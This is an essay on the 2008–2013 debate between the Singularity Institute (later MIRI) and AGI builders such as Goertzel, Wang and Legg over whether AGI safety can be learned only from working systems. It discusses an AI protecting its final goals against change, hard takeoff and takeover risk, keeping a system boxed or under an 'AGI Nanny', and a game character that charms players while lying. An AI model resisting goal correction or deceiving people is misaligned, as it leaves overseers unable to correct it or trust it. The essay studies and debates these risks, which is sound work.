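# Whether AGI Safety Can Be Learned Only by Building Working Systems

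## The people, projects and ideas in the dispute

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a machine with roughly human breadth of ability, unlike a program that only plays chess. Around 2010, a few research groups were trying to build one, while a small non-profit in San Francisco, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, warned that they might end the human race if they succeeded. Both sides thought AGI was coming and could be dangerous, but they disagreed about how people could learn to make it safe. The builders held that people would have to learn safety from working systems, starting with weak ones, and that theorists who had built nothing had little basis for their warnings. The Institute answered that a weak system without a safe design might not stay weak, so the experiment itself was dangerous. Most of the argument took place between 2008 and 2013, in blog posts,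 book chapters and published dialogues.

### The Singularity Institute and Friendly AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, founded the Institute in 2000 and at first wanted to build advanced AI himself. According to Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, the founding mission was to create a safe advanced AI because of the enormous good it could do. Yudkowsky's early papers read as design documents. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he set out the features and cognitive architecture that a benevolent AI would need. The Institute later turned from hastening advanced AI to working on its dangers. Burden finds no clear date for this change, though Yudkowsky has said that he regards most of his work from before 2002 as obsolete.

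"Friendly AI" was the Institute's name for an AGI designed from the start to have goals that are good for humans. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI with "benevolent motivations that are reliably stable under self-improvement". Keeping the motivations stable is most of the difficulty, since the machine they had in mind would rewrite its own code. They thought one might guarantee what such a machine was trying to do, but they did not hope to prove that it would always bring about good results. They compared it to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Nobody could establish by inspecting the program that it would win, but an inspection might show that it searched for winning positions and not losing ones.

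Yudkowsky and colleagues wanted a guarantee, not just good odds, that an agent's goals would stay good as it modified itself. An agent can recover from a failed tactic by updating its picture of the world and trying something else, but one that rewrites itself may have to make a million changes to its code in a row, and any one of them could spoil its goals. They thought that an agent with good goals would help to protect them, much as Gandhi would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill. So they proposed to find a design that preferred to be Friendly, rather than add a conscience to a machine that wanted something else. They thought it might have to learn human values by studying people, since those values were too complicated to write down.

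The Institute planned to work this out before anyone built AGI. Luke Muehlhauser, who became its executive director in 2011, argued to one of the builders in the *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012) that safety research should be sped up and capabilities research slowed down, so that the first superhuman AGI would be safe. The Institute wrote papers, hosted visiting fellows and ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, but did no practical AGI work. In January 2013, after Singularity University had acquired the Summit, the Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to avoid confusion between the two organisations.

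### The builders and their systems

Ben Goertzel chaired an AGI company, Novamente, and had founded the conference series on AGI. His main project was OpenCog, an open-source system based on code from Novamente. As he described it in the *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), OpenCog combined several methods because he didn't trust any of them to be enough alone. One component reasoned about uncertain facts by combining logic with probability theory. Another wrote small programs automatically, with a bias towards simple ones. He estimated in early 2012 that the team had implemented perhaps half of the design. Even the finished code would only be a childlike mind, which people would have to teach by interacting with it, roughly as parents teach children.

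Pei Wang, of Temple University, was developing NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System. He designed it to work with incomplete knowledge and too little time to consider all of that knowledge, so it must act on what it has and revise its beliefs with experience. Such a system also derives new goals from its beliefs, so after some years its goals may be very different from those its designer gave it.

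Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010. In a history of the term "artificial general intelligence", IBM credits him with suggesting the field's name to Goertzel, who made it the title of a 2007 book. Legg's theoretical work with Marcus Hutter treated intelligence as measurable. In 2007 they defined "universal intelligence" as an agent's ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and the compilation *AI AGI definitions timeline* lists this as the first formal definition of the term.

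Legg made a proposal about funding. In a passage that the forum post *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI* reproduces, he described the Institute as betting on a single, highly constrained effort, centrally coordinated and aimed at a provably correct system. He expected that bet to fail. He proposed that a parent organisation act like a venture capital firm, backing several promising teams and dropping those that stalled. General ideas about safety would develop in the background, and once a team began to make serious progress, the effort would go into making its design as safe as possible. His position was milder than Goertzel's or Wang's because he wanted safety theory from the beginning, though he thought the detailed work had to wait for a particular design.

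### Three definitions of AGI

Part of the dispute arises because the participants used "AGI" to mean somewhat different machines. Wang and Goertzel, introducing a volume on the field's foundations, loosely described AGI as research that treats intelligence as a general-purpose capability, and added that its precise definition was one of the questions the field had to settle.

Goertzel provisionally defined intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments using limited computational resources. He told Muehlhauser that he suspected something was missing from any account of intelligence as achieving goals. He also proposed tests that a layman could judge. In one, a robot has to walk into an ordinary American house and work out how to make coffee. In a harder one, it has to enrol at a university, take classes as people do and earn a degree.

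Muehlhauser's definition was close to Goertzel's. He told Wang that by AGI he meant systems that match or exceed humans at using resources efficiently to achieve goals in virtually all domains of interest. In MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), he shortened general intelligence to "efficient cross-domain optimization". For a practical test, he leaned towards one from the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, which a machine passes if it can do the economically important jobs that people do. He expected to replace even that test within twenty years, pointing out that AI researchers in the 1950s had thought chess was the core of human intellect, but the chess programs later built lacked general intelligence.

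Wang used "AGI" to mean a computer system that follows roughly the same principles as the human mind, and he defined intelligence as the ability to adapt to one's environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. By this definition, a system can be intelligent without matching people at any particular task, because what it can do depends on its body and experience as well as its design.

AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, illustrates the gap. Muehlhauser would count a workable approximation of AIXI as AGI. Wang did not regard AIXI as intelligent at all, because it never has to cope with scarcity. He therefore told Muehlhauser that most of the Institute's conclusions about AGI were about a type of system nobody would ever build, and had little bearing on NARS. Muehlhauser replied that his definition was broader and included Wang's systems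 as a special case. That is true, but it does not quite answer the objection. A claim about a broad class has to hold for every kind of system in it, and Wang's complaint was that the Institute had reasoned from one kind and applied the result to the rest.

### Hard takeoff and prototypes

A hard takeoff is a rise from roughly human to far greater intelligence, through self-improvement, that happens too fast for people to intervene. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky and colleagues gave two main reasons to expect a hard takeoff. The first is that if software is the bottleneck, there may be enough spare hardware to run many fast copies of the right program by the time someone writes it. The second is that humans are probably close to the least intelligent species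 that could have built a technological civilisation, so there is no reason for progress to pause at the human level. They conceded that the easy improvements might run out first, which would slow the rise.

In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), Goertzel called a hard takeoff possible, with odds he could not estimate. But he thought it very unlikely until some system had very obviously shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that point to be fairly gradual. On that view, people would have plenty of warning and a long time to study AGI systems in reasonable safety.

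Such systems are prototypes, meaning working systems that people build partly to learn from and that are weaker than the system whose safety is in question. Goertzel called them "early-stage AGI", and his examples included artificial toddlers, helpers for scientists, video game characters, and robot maids and butlers. Wang called them "baby AGIs". A prototype must have some general ability, which is what worried the Institute. A chess program therefore does not qualify, however well it plays.

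### Where the camps overlapped

Goertzel and the Institute had worked together. In 2008 the Institute and Novamente jointly provided the seed money for OpenCog, and Goertzel took the title of Director of Research at the Institute. He later explained that OpenCog was the only research he directed there. The connection weakened after the Institute's leadership passed from Tyler Emerson to Michael Vassar. The Institute decided that OpenCog no longer fell within its focus, and after a while Goertzel gave up the title. He stayed on as an adviser and still held that position when he published his attack on the Institute's central claim.

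The two sides' ideas also overlapped. Goertzel had praised *Creating Friendly AI* warmly when it appeared, and he had his own theoretical safety design, GOLEM, for a self-modifying system that might keep its original goals. He thought it was closer to a provably Friendly AI than anything the Institute had made public, but far too computationally inefficient for anyone to build soon. On the Institute's side, Yudkowsky and colleagues made a substantial concession to the builders in 2010 when they wrote that it would become easier to learn how to reduce the risks as advanced AI came nearer. They concluded from this that early work should go into projects whose benefits would compound over time, and their examples were mostly theoretical.

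### The main texts in order

- 2008: Yudkowsky's chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" came out in an Oxford University Press volume on global catastrophes. When Yudkowsky announced the draft he called it the new standard introduction to Friendly AI, and asked people to redirect their links from *Creating Friendly AI* to it. Late that year he also debated the speed of takeoff with the economist Robin Hanson in a series of blog posts; the collected exchange by Hanson and Yudkowsky includes one titled simply "Hard Takeoff".
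- August 2009: Legg published his post on funding several teams.
- 29 October 2010: Goertzel published his essay, after readers influenced by the Institute had filled the comments under a post about OpenCog with hopes that it would fail. He gave the name "Scary Idea" to the claim that building advanced AGI without a design for provable safety would very probably end the human race.
- January to May 2012: Muehlhauser held his dialogues with Goertzel and, in April, with Wang.
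- 2013: The Institute published posts that drew on computer security, and in particular on what the security expert Bruce Schneier calls the security mindset, the habit of asking how a system can be made to fail.

### What both sides accepted in 2012

Muehlhauser opened his dialogue with Goertzel by listing six points on which they seemed to agree. He put a tidied version to Wang, who accepted it "depending on what is meant by" AGI, and he used the list again in the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012). In the wording that Wang saw, the points come to this:

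1. Involuntary death is bad, and the right technology can avoid it.
2. Humans can enhance themselves by merging with technology.
3. Humanity is on a risky course, because powerful technologies could destroy it, people are often stupid, and they are unlikely to halt technological progress of their own accord.
4. AGI is likely this century.
5. AGI will greatly transform the world, and could be an existential risk or the best thing that ever happens to humanity.
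6. It will take careful effort to make sure that AGI turns out well.

The version Goertzel had accepted in January said that AGI would transform the world "after a slow or hard takeoff". That phrase was gone by April, but neither wording committed anyone to a view about how fast the takeoff would be.

The participants found more to agree on as the conversations went on. Wang and Muehlhauser both said that AGI safety was an important issue and that nobody yet knew enough about it to draw sure conclusions. Muehlhauser also granted that Friendly AI might be incoherent and that it looked impossible at the time, but he thought it needed research because there might be no other way to a good future. Goertzel admitted in the *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012) that his confidence in a benevolent OpenCog was an intuition he could not fully justify. He could rationally defend only the claim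 that a finished system, properly raised, might plausibly turn out well.

Muehlhauser, Wang and Goertzel disagreed about the order of the work. Muehlhauser wanted people to solve as much of the safety problem as they could before they knew how to build AGI. When asked whether safe AGI should come before AGI, Wang said no, because he thought people would learn most of what they needed by raising baby AGIs. Goertzel wanted to build and study early-stage systems before deciding whether to go further. All three could agree that AGI would need careful effort, because that statement didn't specify when the effort had to start or whether it needed a machine to work on.

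## The argument that safety has to be learned from built systems

The builders' view can mean at least three different things, and they did not all hold the same one:

1. Experiments with early AGI systems help people to make later ones safe.
2. Most of what people learn about AGI safety will come from such experiments.
3. Until people know how to build an AGI, they can know nothing about how to make one safe.

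Nobody in the dispute denied that experiments help. One reader of the dialogue between Muehlhauser and Wang thought this was the part of Wang's position the Institute most needed to consider. The reader wrote that working everything out on paper might not be enough, so a Friendly AI might need some testing on toy models before launch. Another reader answered that no competent programmer would release a complex program without testing it. A third pointed out that Wang was asking for more than testing, which checks a finished design against a standard. He wanted the requirements and the design to change as the system took shape, and he expected people to learn from the system what the standard should be.

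Goertzel came closest to the claim that most safety knowledge will come from experiments. He expected people to work with early systems, theorise about the results, and learn over years and decades which features of an AGI make a good outcome likely. He wanted theory and experiment to develop together, as in other sciences.

Wang made the strongest claim on 12 April 2012, when he wrote that if people don't know how to build an AGI, "there is no chance for us to know ...". Two days earlier he had called such knowledge only very unlikely. In *Safe Baby AGI*, Bieger, Thórisson and Wang (2015) wrote that until people have running AGI systems to study, any proposal about their safety can rest only on weak conjecture. This is milder than Wang's 2012 claim because it allows such proposals some basis.

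The strong claim requires only knowing how to build an AGI, so a person with a correct and complete design on paper would meet Wang's condition without running an experiment. The claim is also hard to hold consistently. In the same exchange, Wang told Muehlhauser that an AGI's goals would drift from the ones its designer gave it, and that no design could guarantee safety. He made these claims about AGI safety when nobody had built an AGI. Wang could reply that his work on NARS had given him the right idea of how to build one. But then the claim would count only against people with the wrong theory of intelligence, and the Institute thought its own theory was right.

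### Goertzel's four steps

Near the end of his 2010 essay, which the think tank IEET also published, Goertzel set out how people could come to understand AGI ethics:

1. Build some early-stage AGI systems.
2. Study these systems empirically, with attention to their ethics as well as their cognition.
3. Try to reach a solid theory of AGI intelligence and ethics, using both conceptual arguments and experimental data.
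4. Decide collectively, as humanity, what to do next in the light of that theory.

He said people might, for example, go ahead and create a superhuman AI capable of a hard takeoff, pause AGI development because of the risks, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over the human race and stop dangerous technologies from going wrong. He did not say which he expected, but he argued that people would know far more when they chose than they did in 2010.

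Goertzel's plan includes the option to pause, since the experiments might count against going further. This makes it more cautious than the hostile commenters on his OpenCog post acknowledged. He thought most AI researchers would find something like it sensible. Only people who already believed the Scary Idea would object, he wrote, because they feared that an early system would take off while people were studying it. He was more worried that malicious people would get hold of early-stage AGIs and misuse them, or use them to build something superhuman in a hurry.

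The last step is the weakest. In the same essay, Goertzel wrote that the human race was not going to halt technological progress voluntarily, whatever he or anyone else did. Two years later, he and Joel Pitt, a colleague at Novamente, argued the point at length in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012). They considered whether governments could ban AGI research before or after an "AGI Sputnik moment", an achievement that convinces politicians and the public that human-level AGI is near. They thought that before that moment, no government could distinguish AGI from ordinary AI clearly enough to write the difference into law, and no government would give up ordinary AI. After it, the benefits would be so obvious that some countries would continue the research. Other countries would struggle to detect this research, since it leaves no physical trace like that of a nuclear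 test.

If that is right, people who reached the fourth step might learn that they should pause but be unable to. Evidence of danger from a real system would probably persuade more people than the Institute's arguments did. That is a reason to do the experiments, but the evidence would not make cheating any easier to detect.

The problem with the AGI Nanny is that building a safe one would already require much of the knowledge it was meant to give people time to find. Goertzel and Pitt described it as a system of at least human intelligence, with the power to watch and police the world but no inclination to modify itself. It would give up control once people understood AGI well enough to go further. Goertzel and Pitt saw no reason in principle why this could not work, but they admitted that the Nanny might behave unpredictably and that the same technology might work equally well for building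 a self-improving AGI.

### What the studying would involve

*Nine Ways* is the best guide to what Goertzel meant by the vague instruction "Study their ethics". He and Pitt doubted that anyone could guarantee a Friendly AGI, so they looked for ways to make one more likely, using OpenCog as their example.

Goertzel and Pitt began with what an ethical machine would have to learn. They matched each of six kinds of human memory with a kind of ethical knowledge. Memory of past episodes lets someone judge a new situation by its likeness to an old one. Memory for facts supports reasoning from principles, and memory for skills supports the habit of doing right without stopping to think. The other three cover sharing another person's feelings, noticing when a situation raises an ethical question, and managing one's own goals. A mature mind would balance all six. This gives an experimenter something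 definite to look for, since a system might reason well about a principle and still fail to notice the situations where it applies.

The teaching was to happen in video games, where human players would teach characters that OpenCog controlled. They would reward or reproach a character for its choices and explain why. The character would also watch how its teachers treated everyone else, so the teachers would have to follow their own principles. They would repeat the lessons in each game world and each robot body, until the system had enough varied experience to work out what the cases had in common.

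The lessons would also have to suit the system's stage of development. A system that had not yet learned to share with its peers, for example, would learn little from a lecture on the nature of justice. In 2008, Goertzel and Stephan Bugaj had described four successive stages: "pre-ethical", "conventional", "mature" and "enlightened". They drew on the psychologists Lawrence Kohlberg, who studied how people reason about justice, and Carol Gilligan, who emphasised empathy.

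Goertzel and Pitt hoped that many players could eventually train a system in parallel. As a rough measure of a character's success, they suggested counting how often players returned to interact with it or helped it reach its goals. They conceded that social acceptance is not easy to measure. Even a good measure of it would be a doubtful guide to ethics, because a character that charmed players while lying to them would score well.

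Very little of this had happened by 2012. The OpenCog characters then had simple drives, such as keeping up their energy, reducing uncertainty and seeking company. Goertzel and Pitt said they had not chosen these drives to promote friendliness. The team was trying to understand how the drives interacted, and did not yet know whether it would find any general principles. So *Nine Ways* proposes experiments on machine ethics but reports no safety results from a running system.

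One part of the plan also requires some safety work to come first. Goertzel and Pitt wanted the early stages of self-improvement to go slowly, with people closely involved. They noted that nobody had experimented with this kind of self-improvement, and that it might run into bottlenecks or speed up in unforeseen ways. Their precaution was to keep the system in constant contact with people and other AGIs, which they recognised as almost the opposite of the usual proposal to lock it in a box. But this works only if the system already has a strong motive to consult others before it changes itself, so the designers would have to get that motive right before running the experiment.

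They also argued for starting early. Computers and programming tools keep improving, so the same ideas for AGI would take longer to develop in 2012 than in 2022, and the slower pace would let ethical theory keep up with practical work. This is plausible for the first few years. But developers would keep their early work as the hardware improved. The most capable systems, the ones that matter for safety, would still arrive when development was fastest, and perhaps sooner than if everyone had waited.

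Goertzel and Pitt ended by saying that research on each of their nine points could proceed largely independently of any particular AGI design. This position is incompatible with Wang's strong claim and allows for more early theory than Goertzel's essay did.

### Wang's argument from education

Wang gave a reason why experiments should be necessary, where Goertzel mostly appealed to the normal practice of science. Put together from his messages of April 2012, the argument has four premises:

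1. Intelligence is the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources.
2. The goals that an adaptive system pursues change with its experience, so its designer cannot fix them in advance.
3. The safety of such a system therefore depends mainly on its education, which means controlling its experience, especially in its early years.
4. Nobody can prove a theory of AGI education in advance, so people will learn most of it by interacting with baby AGIs.

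He concluded that it was a mistake to try to work out how to make AGI safe before AGI exists. He called the design of an intelligent system "morally neutral", because systems with the same design and the same initial goals could develop very different goals from different experiences. He wrote that nobody can design a safe AI, just as nobody can require parents to have only babies who will never become criminals.

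The first premise is easy to accept if it means only that an AGI will have limits. Bieger and colleagues pointed out that even a very powerful AI has finite resources and cannot draw all of the infinitely many conclusions open to it at any moment, so it will make mistakes. No one at the Institute needed to deny this. Wang's argument also requires that an intelligent system keep learning from experience throughout its life, and it is less clear that every powerful machine has to do that. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a 2026 conversation with the debate host Liron Shapira, Goertzel described how companies make large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They train a model, freeze it, and then use the frozen model, which can learn only a little within a conversation. Goertzel did not think this was the way to AGI, and by Wang's definition such a model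 is hardly intelligent. But Goertzel also said that these models write essays, do mathematics and control robots, so a machine can evidently become very capable without being the kind of system that Wang's argument is about.

### Whether an AGI would keep its goals

Muehlhauser disputed the second premise on 19 April. He agreed that an AGI's instrumental goals, which it pursues as means to other ends, would change as it learned. But he thought an advanced AGI would have a reason to protect its final goals, which it pursues for their own sake, because an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals, good or bad, if it still has them in the future. He took this argument from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and it generalises the Institute's example of Gandhi and the pill.

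If this is right, design matters a great deal. Muehlhauser imagined a superintelligent machine whose only final goal was to finish Super Mario Bros. within thirty minutes. We couldn't predict every move it would make, but we could be fairly confident that it would finish the game. Likewise, a superintelligent machine with badly chosen final goals would be very good at achieving those goals.

Wang did not answer directly. The next day he wrote that both sides had made their beliefs clear and that readers could judge for themselves. His earlier messages contain two partial answers. One is that fixed goals do not fully determine behaviour, which also depends on the system's knowledge and resources. Muehlhauser had already accepted that, and it doesn't affect his point about final goals.

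In the other, more serious answer, Wang said it was wrong to assume that a system's initial goals would always dominate its decisions. As one reader explained, Wang's proposed system keeps its original goals, but the goals it derives from them may come to matter more. To protect its final goals, Bostrom's agent has to notice that they are about to change, judge the change by those same goals and block it. In a system like Wang's, each new belief might shift the balance between goals slightly, so there might never be a single change for the system to notice and block.

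Muehlhauser spoke only of advanced AGIs, so he and Wang may both have been right, about different stages of development. A system's goals might drift while it is weak, until it becomes able to protect whatever goals it has at that point. Education would matter very much until then, but afterward any mistakes the teachers had made would be permanent.

Wang's argument would hardly be reassuring even if every stage of it were right. One reader said that if an AGI's goals are unpredictable, Wang had to either show that such systems would be safe or speak out against building them. Another accepted for the sake of argument that nobody can design a safe AI. The reader wrote that this would be a good reason not to fund safety research, but no reason to continue research into making AI more capable. Wang thought nobody yet had the evidence or arguments to ask other researchers to slow down.

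### Whether education would make it safe

The same reader objected that people are bad at raising children, who "routinely grow up to be awful people", and that an AGI would lack the familiar drives and physical limits that make most humans predictable. Wang had already told Muehlhauser that even controlling a system's experience could not guarantee safety, and that full control was impossible in practice.

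Other readers defended him. One said that most children grow up to be average people, not Genghis Khan, and that an AGI as good as the average person would be acceptable. Someone asked how dangerous an average person with superhuman power would be. The defender answered that some people are already far more intelligent than the rest and nobody fears them much. This does not settle the question, because even the most intelligent people depend on others and can be stopped by them, and the Institute was worried about a machine without those limits.

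The better defence was that AGI developers would have advantages that no parent has. They could monitor the system's thoughts, copy the versions that turned out well, and raise the system in a virtual world they controlled. The results might then vary much less than they do with children. Developers get these advantages only once they have a system to work on, so this defence also supports the wider case for learning safety by building systems.

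Even if experience shapes goals, it doesn't follow that safety comes mainly from education. A reader pointed out that no amount of upbringing would make a human as self-sacrificing as a worker ant, because most of the difference between the two species is innate. Teaching depends on the pupil's existing disposition to respond to it. Wang accepted that the initial goals matter, but he didn't say how much of a child's response to teaching is innate, and his third premise depends on the answer.

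The comparison with children also raises a problem for the fourth premise. Wang held that a serious theory of education for AGIs requires a good understanding of how the system works. Yet parents learned to bring up children long before anyone knew much about the brain, partly because they had been children themselves. The comparison therefore supports learning by interaction, but because nobody has been an AGI, it gives little reason to think that people would learn as easily from a baby AGI as from a baby.

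Wang's argument also assumes that an AGI will have a baby stage. A reader of Muehlhauser and Wang (2012) thought it self-evident, at least to researchers trying to copy the brain's methods, that an AGI would start out like a human child. Bieger and colleagues wrote in 2015 that any practical AGI would have to begin in a relatively harmless, baby-like state, and that its caretakers should let it develop only as far as they were comfortable with. Bieger's group wanted people to teach it peaceful ways of getting things done and the value of relationships, and to use what they observed to improve the whole system, including its safety.

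As Goertzel told Shapira, large language models learned from the text of the whole internet, not through life experience. They were weak at the start of training, but nobody used that period to bring them up as Wang had imagined. If AGI comes from a similar process, its developers could still learn from earlier, weaker models, but not from the long childhood Wang was counting on.

### Legg's proposal

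Legg's funding proposal of August 2009 rests on the more modest idea that detailed safety work depends on the design. Nobody then knew which approach to AGI would succeed, and work on one design's safety might be wasted if that design failed. So he wanted the parent organisation to fund several teams and leave the detailed safety work until one of them was making serious progress.

Legg's plan avoided the main weakness of Wang's position. Legg was arguing about when to spend the money, and he didn't have to claim that nothing could be known in advance or rely on a particular view of what intelligence is. His plan also gave theorists something to do from the first day.

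Legg's plan depends on someone recognising serious progress while there is still time to act on it, which may be difficult. Goertzel and Pitt reported that a recent workshop of a dozen AGI experts, held largely to devise tests for partial progress towards human-level AGI, had reached no definite conclusions. The leading team would also have to accept a change of priorities just when it was ahead. The parent organisation could threaten to withdraw its money, but a team that has just made a breakthrough is the most likely to find money elsewhere. The plan works best if progress is gradual and the leading team has no close rivals.

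### Goertzel's version in 2026

Goertzel still held his view when he debated Shapira in 2026. He compared alignment, which means giving an AI goals that fit with what people want, to raising children. Goertzel, who has five children, said it was not that hard to raise a child to be warm and compassionate. Shapira objected that it is difficult to tell how much of the compassion was there already. Goertzel agreed that the capability is built in. He said the designers of an AGI would have to supply the equivalent by giving it an architecture that tries to understand itself and others, with compassion among its top goals. People would then raise it by working with it on useful things. Goertzel relied on design much more than Wang did, though he thought the job no harder than other major feats of engineering.

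By then Goertzel's team had built OmegaCLAW, an agent that combines a language model with a long-term symbolic memory and can rewrite its own code while chatting with a user. Sometimes it misunderstood what a user wanted and did the wrong thing. Sometimes it changed its code so badly that it stopped working. The team responded by having it clone itself and test each change on the clone first. This is a real but small safety lesson from a built system, and a cautious programmer might have recommended the same thing beforehand. The team had not yet added the goal system meant to make the agent compassionate, and Goertzel expected to start studying how alignment holds up in such systems in the autumn.

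He noted that this work is hard to do safely because much of what made OmegaCLAW interesting was its connection to the internet, where it could look for new facts to reason from. The team learned less from a similar but isolated system with limited data.

Goertzel no longer defended experiments simply as the usual way of doing science. "I didn't want it to be that way", he told Shapira. He had spent much of the previous year studying mathematically whether a system keeps its goals when it modifies itself. He convinced himself that a system above a certain level of intelligence could keep beneficial goals with high probability, because it could simulate the effects of a change before making it. He could not show the same for a system of barely human intelligence, because it has too few resources to model itself well. He said that MIRI's researchers had run into much the same problem, since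 they had elegant theory for machines with almost unlimited computing power but little that applied to smaller ones.

This is better support for the builders than anything Goertzel offered in 2010, because it comes from someone who tried the theoretical route and got stuck. But his mathematics applies to systems far stronger than any he can build, and his experiments apply to systems he considers too weak to be dangerous. Neither covers the period he thought most dangerous, from the first human-level AGI to superintelligence. He didn't regard the theory as hopeless. He thought the main obstacle was the lack of a formal model of the human world, and he complained that people were not putting resources into even much simpler projects of that kind.

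His timetable had shortened considerably. In 2010 he expected years or decades of study before anyone had to decide what to do next. In 2026 he expected human-level AGI in about 2029, give or take a few years, and a significantly superhuman system six to twelve months later. He had also lost faith in the collective decision that was to complete his four steps. He said a benevolent world government that could speed up or slow down AGI for the common good was a pleasant idea for science fiction, but geopolitics was not moving toward one. When Shapira asked whether he would turn a dial that doubled the speed of everyone's AI research, he said yes, because he thought his own group would get there first.

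## What can be learned before there is a system to study

Wang's strong claim was that people who don't know how to build an AGI can know nothing about how to make one safe. One clear counterexample would refute it, and Muehlhauser thought he had many. In his last message in their dialogue, he pointed to his list of open problems, *So You Want to Save the World* (2012), and said that most of them did not require knowing how to build an AGI first. Wang's reply the next day did not discuss the list.

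### The 2012 list of open problems

Muehlhauser sorted the problems into safe architectures, safe goals and strategy. He called the list very preliminary and thought he had probably stated every problem on it poorly. He conceded in *Proposal for "Open Problems in Friendly AI"* that it gave only broad categories of questions, and that the Institute had not yet explained much of its technical agenda. He also thought much of the agenda should stay secret, which made his claim hard for a builder to check.

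One problem on the list is how to work out what people want, in a form a machine could use. The usual form is a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, and the agent picks the option with the highest average. Human choices don't fit one. In a 1979 experiment, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that most people preferred a sure gain of 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, and most preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. If *u* is the utility function and gaining nothing counts as zero, the first preference means *u*(3,000) is more than 0.8 × *u*(4,000), and the second means it is less. Anyone who wants to give a machine human preferences has to decide how to handle such conflicts.

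This research does not need an AGI, because it studies people. Wang objected that people hardly ever agree on anything, so he wondered where the specification of an AGI's goals would come from. That disagreement is a good reason to expect the research to be hard, but building a baby AGI would not settle it either. Wang's better point was that even a system with the right goals could do damage out of ignorance in a situation it had never encountered.

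Another problem on the list is how an agent can trust a rewritten version of itself. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, in some formal system T, that the action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. The successor will act only on proofs in T, so the agent could trust it if the agent could prove that whatever T proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves P, then P" only when T can already prove P. So unless T is inconsistent, the agent cannot establish in general that its successor's proofs are trustworthy. It can approve a successor that uses a weaker system, but then each generation can prove less than the one before.

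Building such an agent would not change the theorem, so a builder could not fairly call this problem empty, but could object that it concerns the wrong kind of machine. NARS acts without requiring proofs, and Wang told Muehlhauser that AGI safety depended on empirical conclusions, which strong evidence can support but never prove.

The list also includes the "five-and-ten problem", a fault in how an agent might reason about its own choices. An agent choosing between $5 and $10 considers taking the $5. It knows that it always takes the larger sum, so it infers that $5 must be more than $10, and takes it. A reader pointed out that Muehlhauser had at first described a different problem under this name. The reader noticed this without running anything, so it is some evidence that people can catch mistakes in this kind of work before there is a system to test.

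Someone who thinks safety can be learned only by building systems would have a stronger case on the question of what happens to an agent's goal when its picture of the world changes. Suppose someone tells a machine to increase the caloric in a room, caloric being the fluid that chemists once thought heat was made of. The machine then learns that caloric doesn't exist. Its goal no longer refers to anything, so it might settle on increasing molecular motion, or on something its designers would find bizarre. People can foresee this problem and look for remedies in simplified agents, as a 2011 paper by De Blanc began to do. But how serious the problem is depends on how a machine stores its goals and how its concepts change. Without a design to examine, a theorist can't say whether a real AGI would have it.

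These examples are enough to refute Wang's strong claim, but they don't show that safety theory and AGI design are separate subjects. Muehlhauser's list suggests that the two overlap. He wrote that most of the work on safe architectures would bring both Friendly and unfriendly AI closer, and would make unfriendly AI in particular easier to develop. Wang's condition was only that people know how to build an AGI. Some of the work on the list would help meet that condition, so it can't count as a way to learn about safety without meeting it.

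The Institute later chose its problems with this dispute more clearly in mind. One criterion in *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* was that people could not leave the problem to precursors of the system they were aiming for. But a participant in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) expected some strategic insights to come only "from trying to build the systems".

### Goertzel's objections to provable safety

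The Institute hoped for proofs as well as partial results. In the 2010 essay that IEET published, Goertzel doubted that a provably safe AGI was feasible. He complained that people rarely explained what "provably" meant. He thought it could mean, at most, that an AGI's safety followed from mathematical arguments and assumptions that some responsible party found reasonable.

He objected from physics that such proofs describe mathematical computers, while real computers are physical objects. Applying a proof to a real computer requires assuming certain laws of physics, which scientists have sometimes revised radically. He added that no proof could rule out an alien race that was waiting for us to reach an IQ of 333 before swooping down to eat us. The proof does depend on assumptions, but lessons from experiments also assume that the world will go on working as it has, so a revolution in physics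 would be just as bad for them. Past revolutions have also left predictions about ordinary machines mostly unchanged. A more practical worry is that the proof's model of the computer leaves out something physicists already understand, such as the radiation the computer gives off.

Goertzel also argued that nobody knew how to define safety precisely enough. Someone might prove that a certain kind of AGI would always pursue a goal G, and still be unable to write down a G that captured what people mean by "safety" or "Friendliness". He thought human values were fuzzy and always shifting, and that people grasp them mostly through experience and empathy, not explicit rules. An AGI would probably learn them best by interacting with people, which makes guarantees difficult. This is his most serious objection, because a perfect proof about the wrong goal would provide no protection. It doesn't rule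 out a more limited proof that a system will keep whatever goal it starts with.

His last objection was to that more limited proof. He strongly suspected that any highly intelligent system with realistic computing power would have to be somewhat unpredictable. He said that neuroscience, his practical design work and his theoretical work all supported this, but he did not derive it from any of them. The Institute could answer that a system can make unpredictable moves and still have a predictable aim, as Deep Blue did. That is true only if the part of the system that protects the aim is predictable. A machine short of computing power has to take shortcuts there too, when it judges whether a change to its own code is safe.

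### GOLEM

Goertzel meant GOLEM, his own design for a system that keeps its goals, as a shell around another AGI system such as OpenCog. The name stands for Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture. An Operating Program decides what the system does at any given time. As Goertzel's *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) describes it, the rest of the machinery looks for something better to put in its place:

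1. A Searcher looks through possible programs for good candidates.
2. A Predictor estimates how likely each possible future would be with a given candidate in charge.
3. A Goal Evaluator scores each of those futures by how well it fulfils the system's goal.
4. A Metaprogram installs the candidate with the best prospects. It looks for better versions of the Searcher and the Predictor too.
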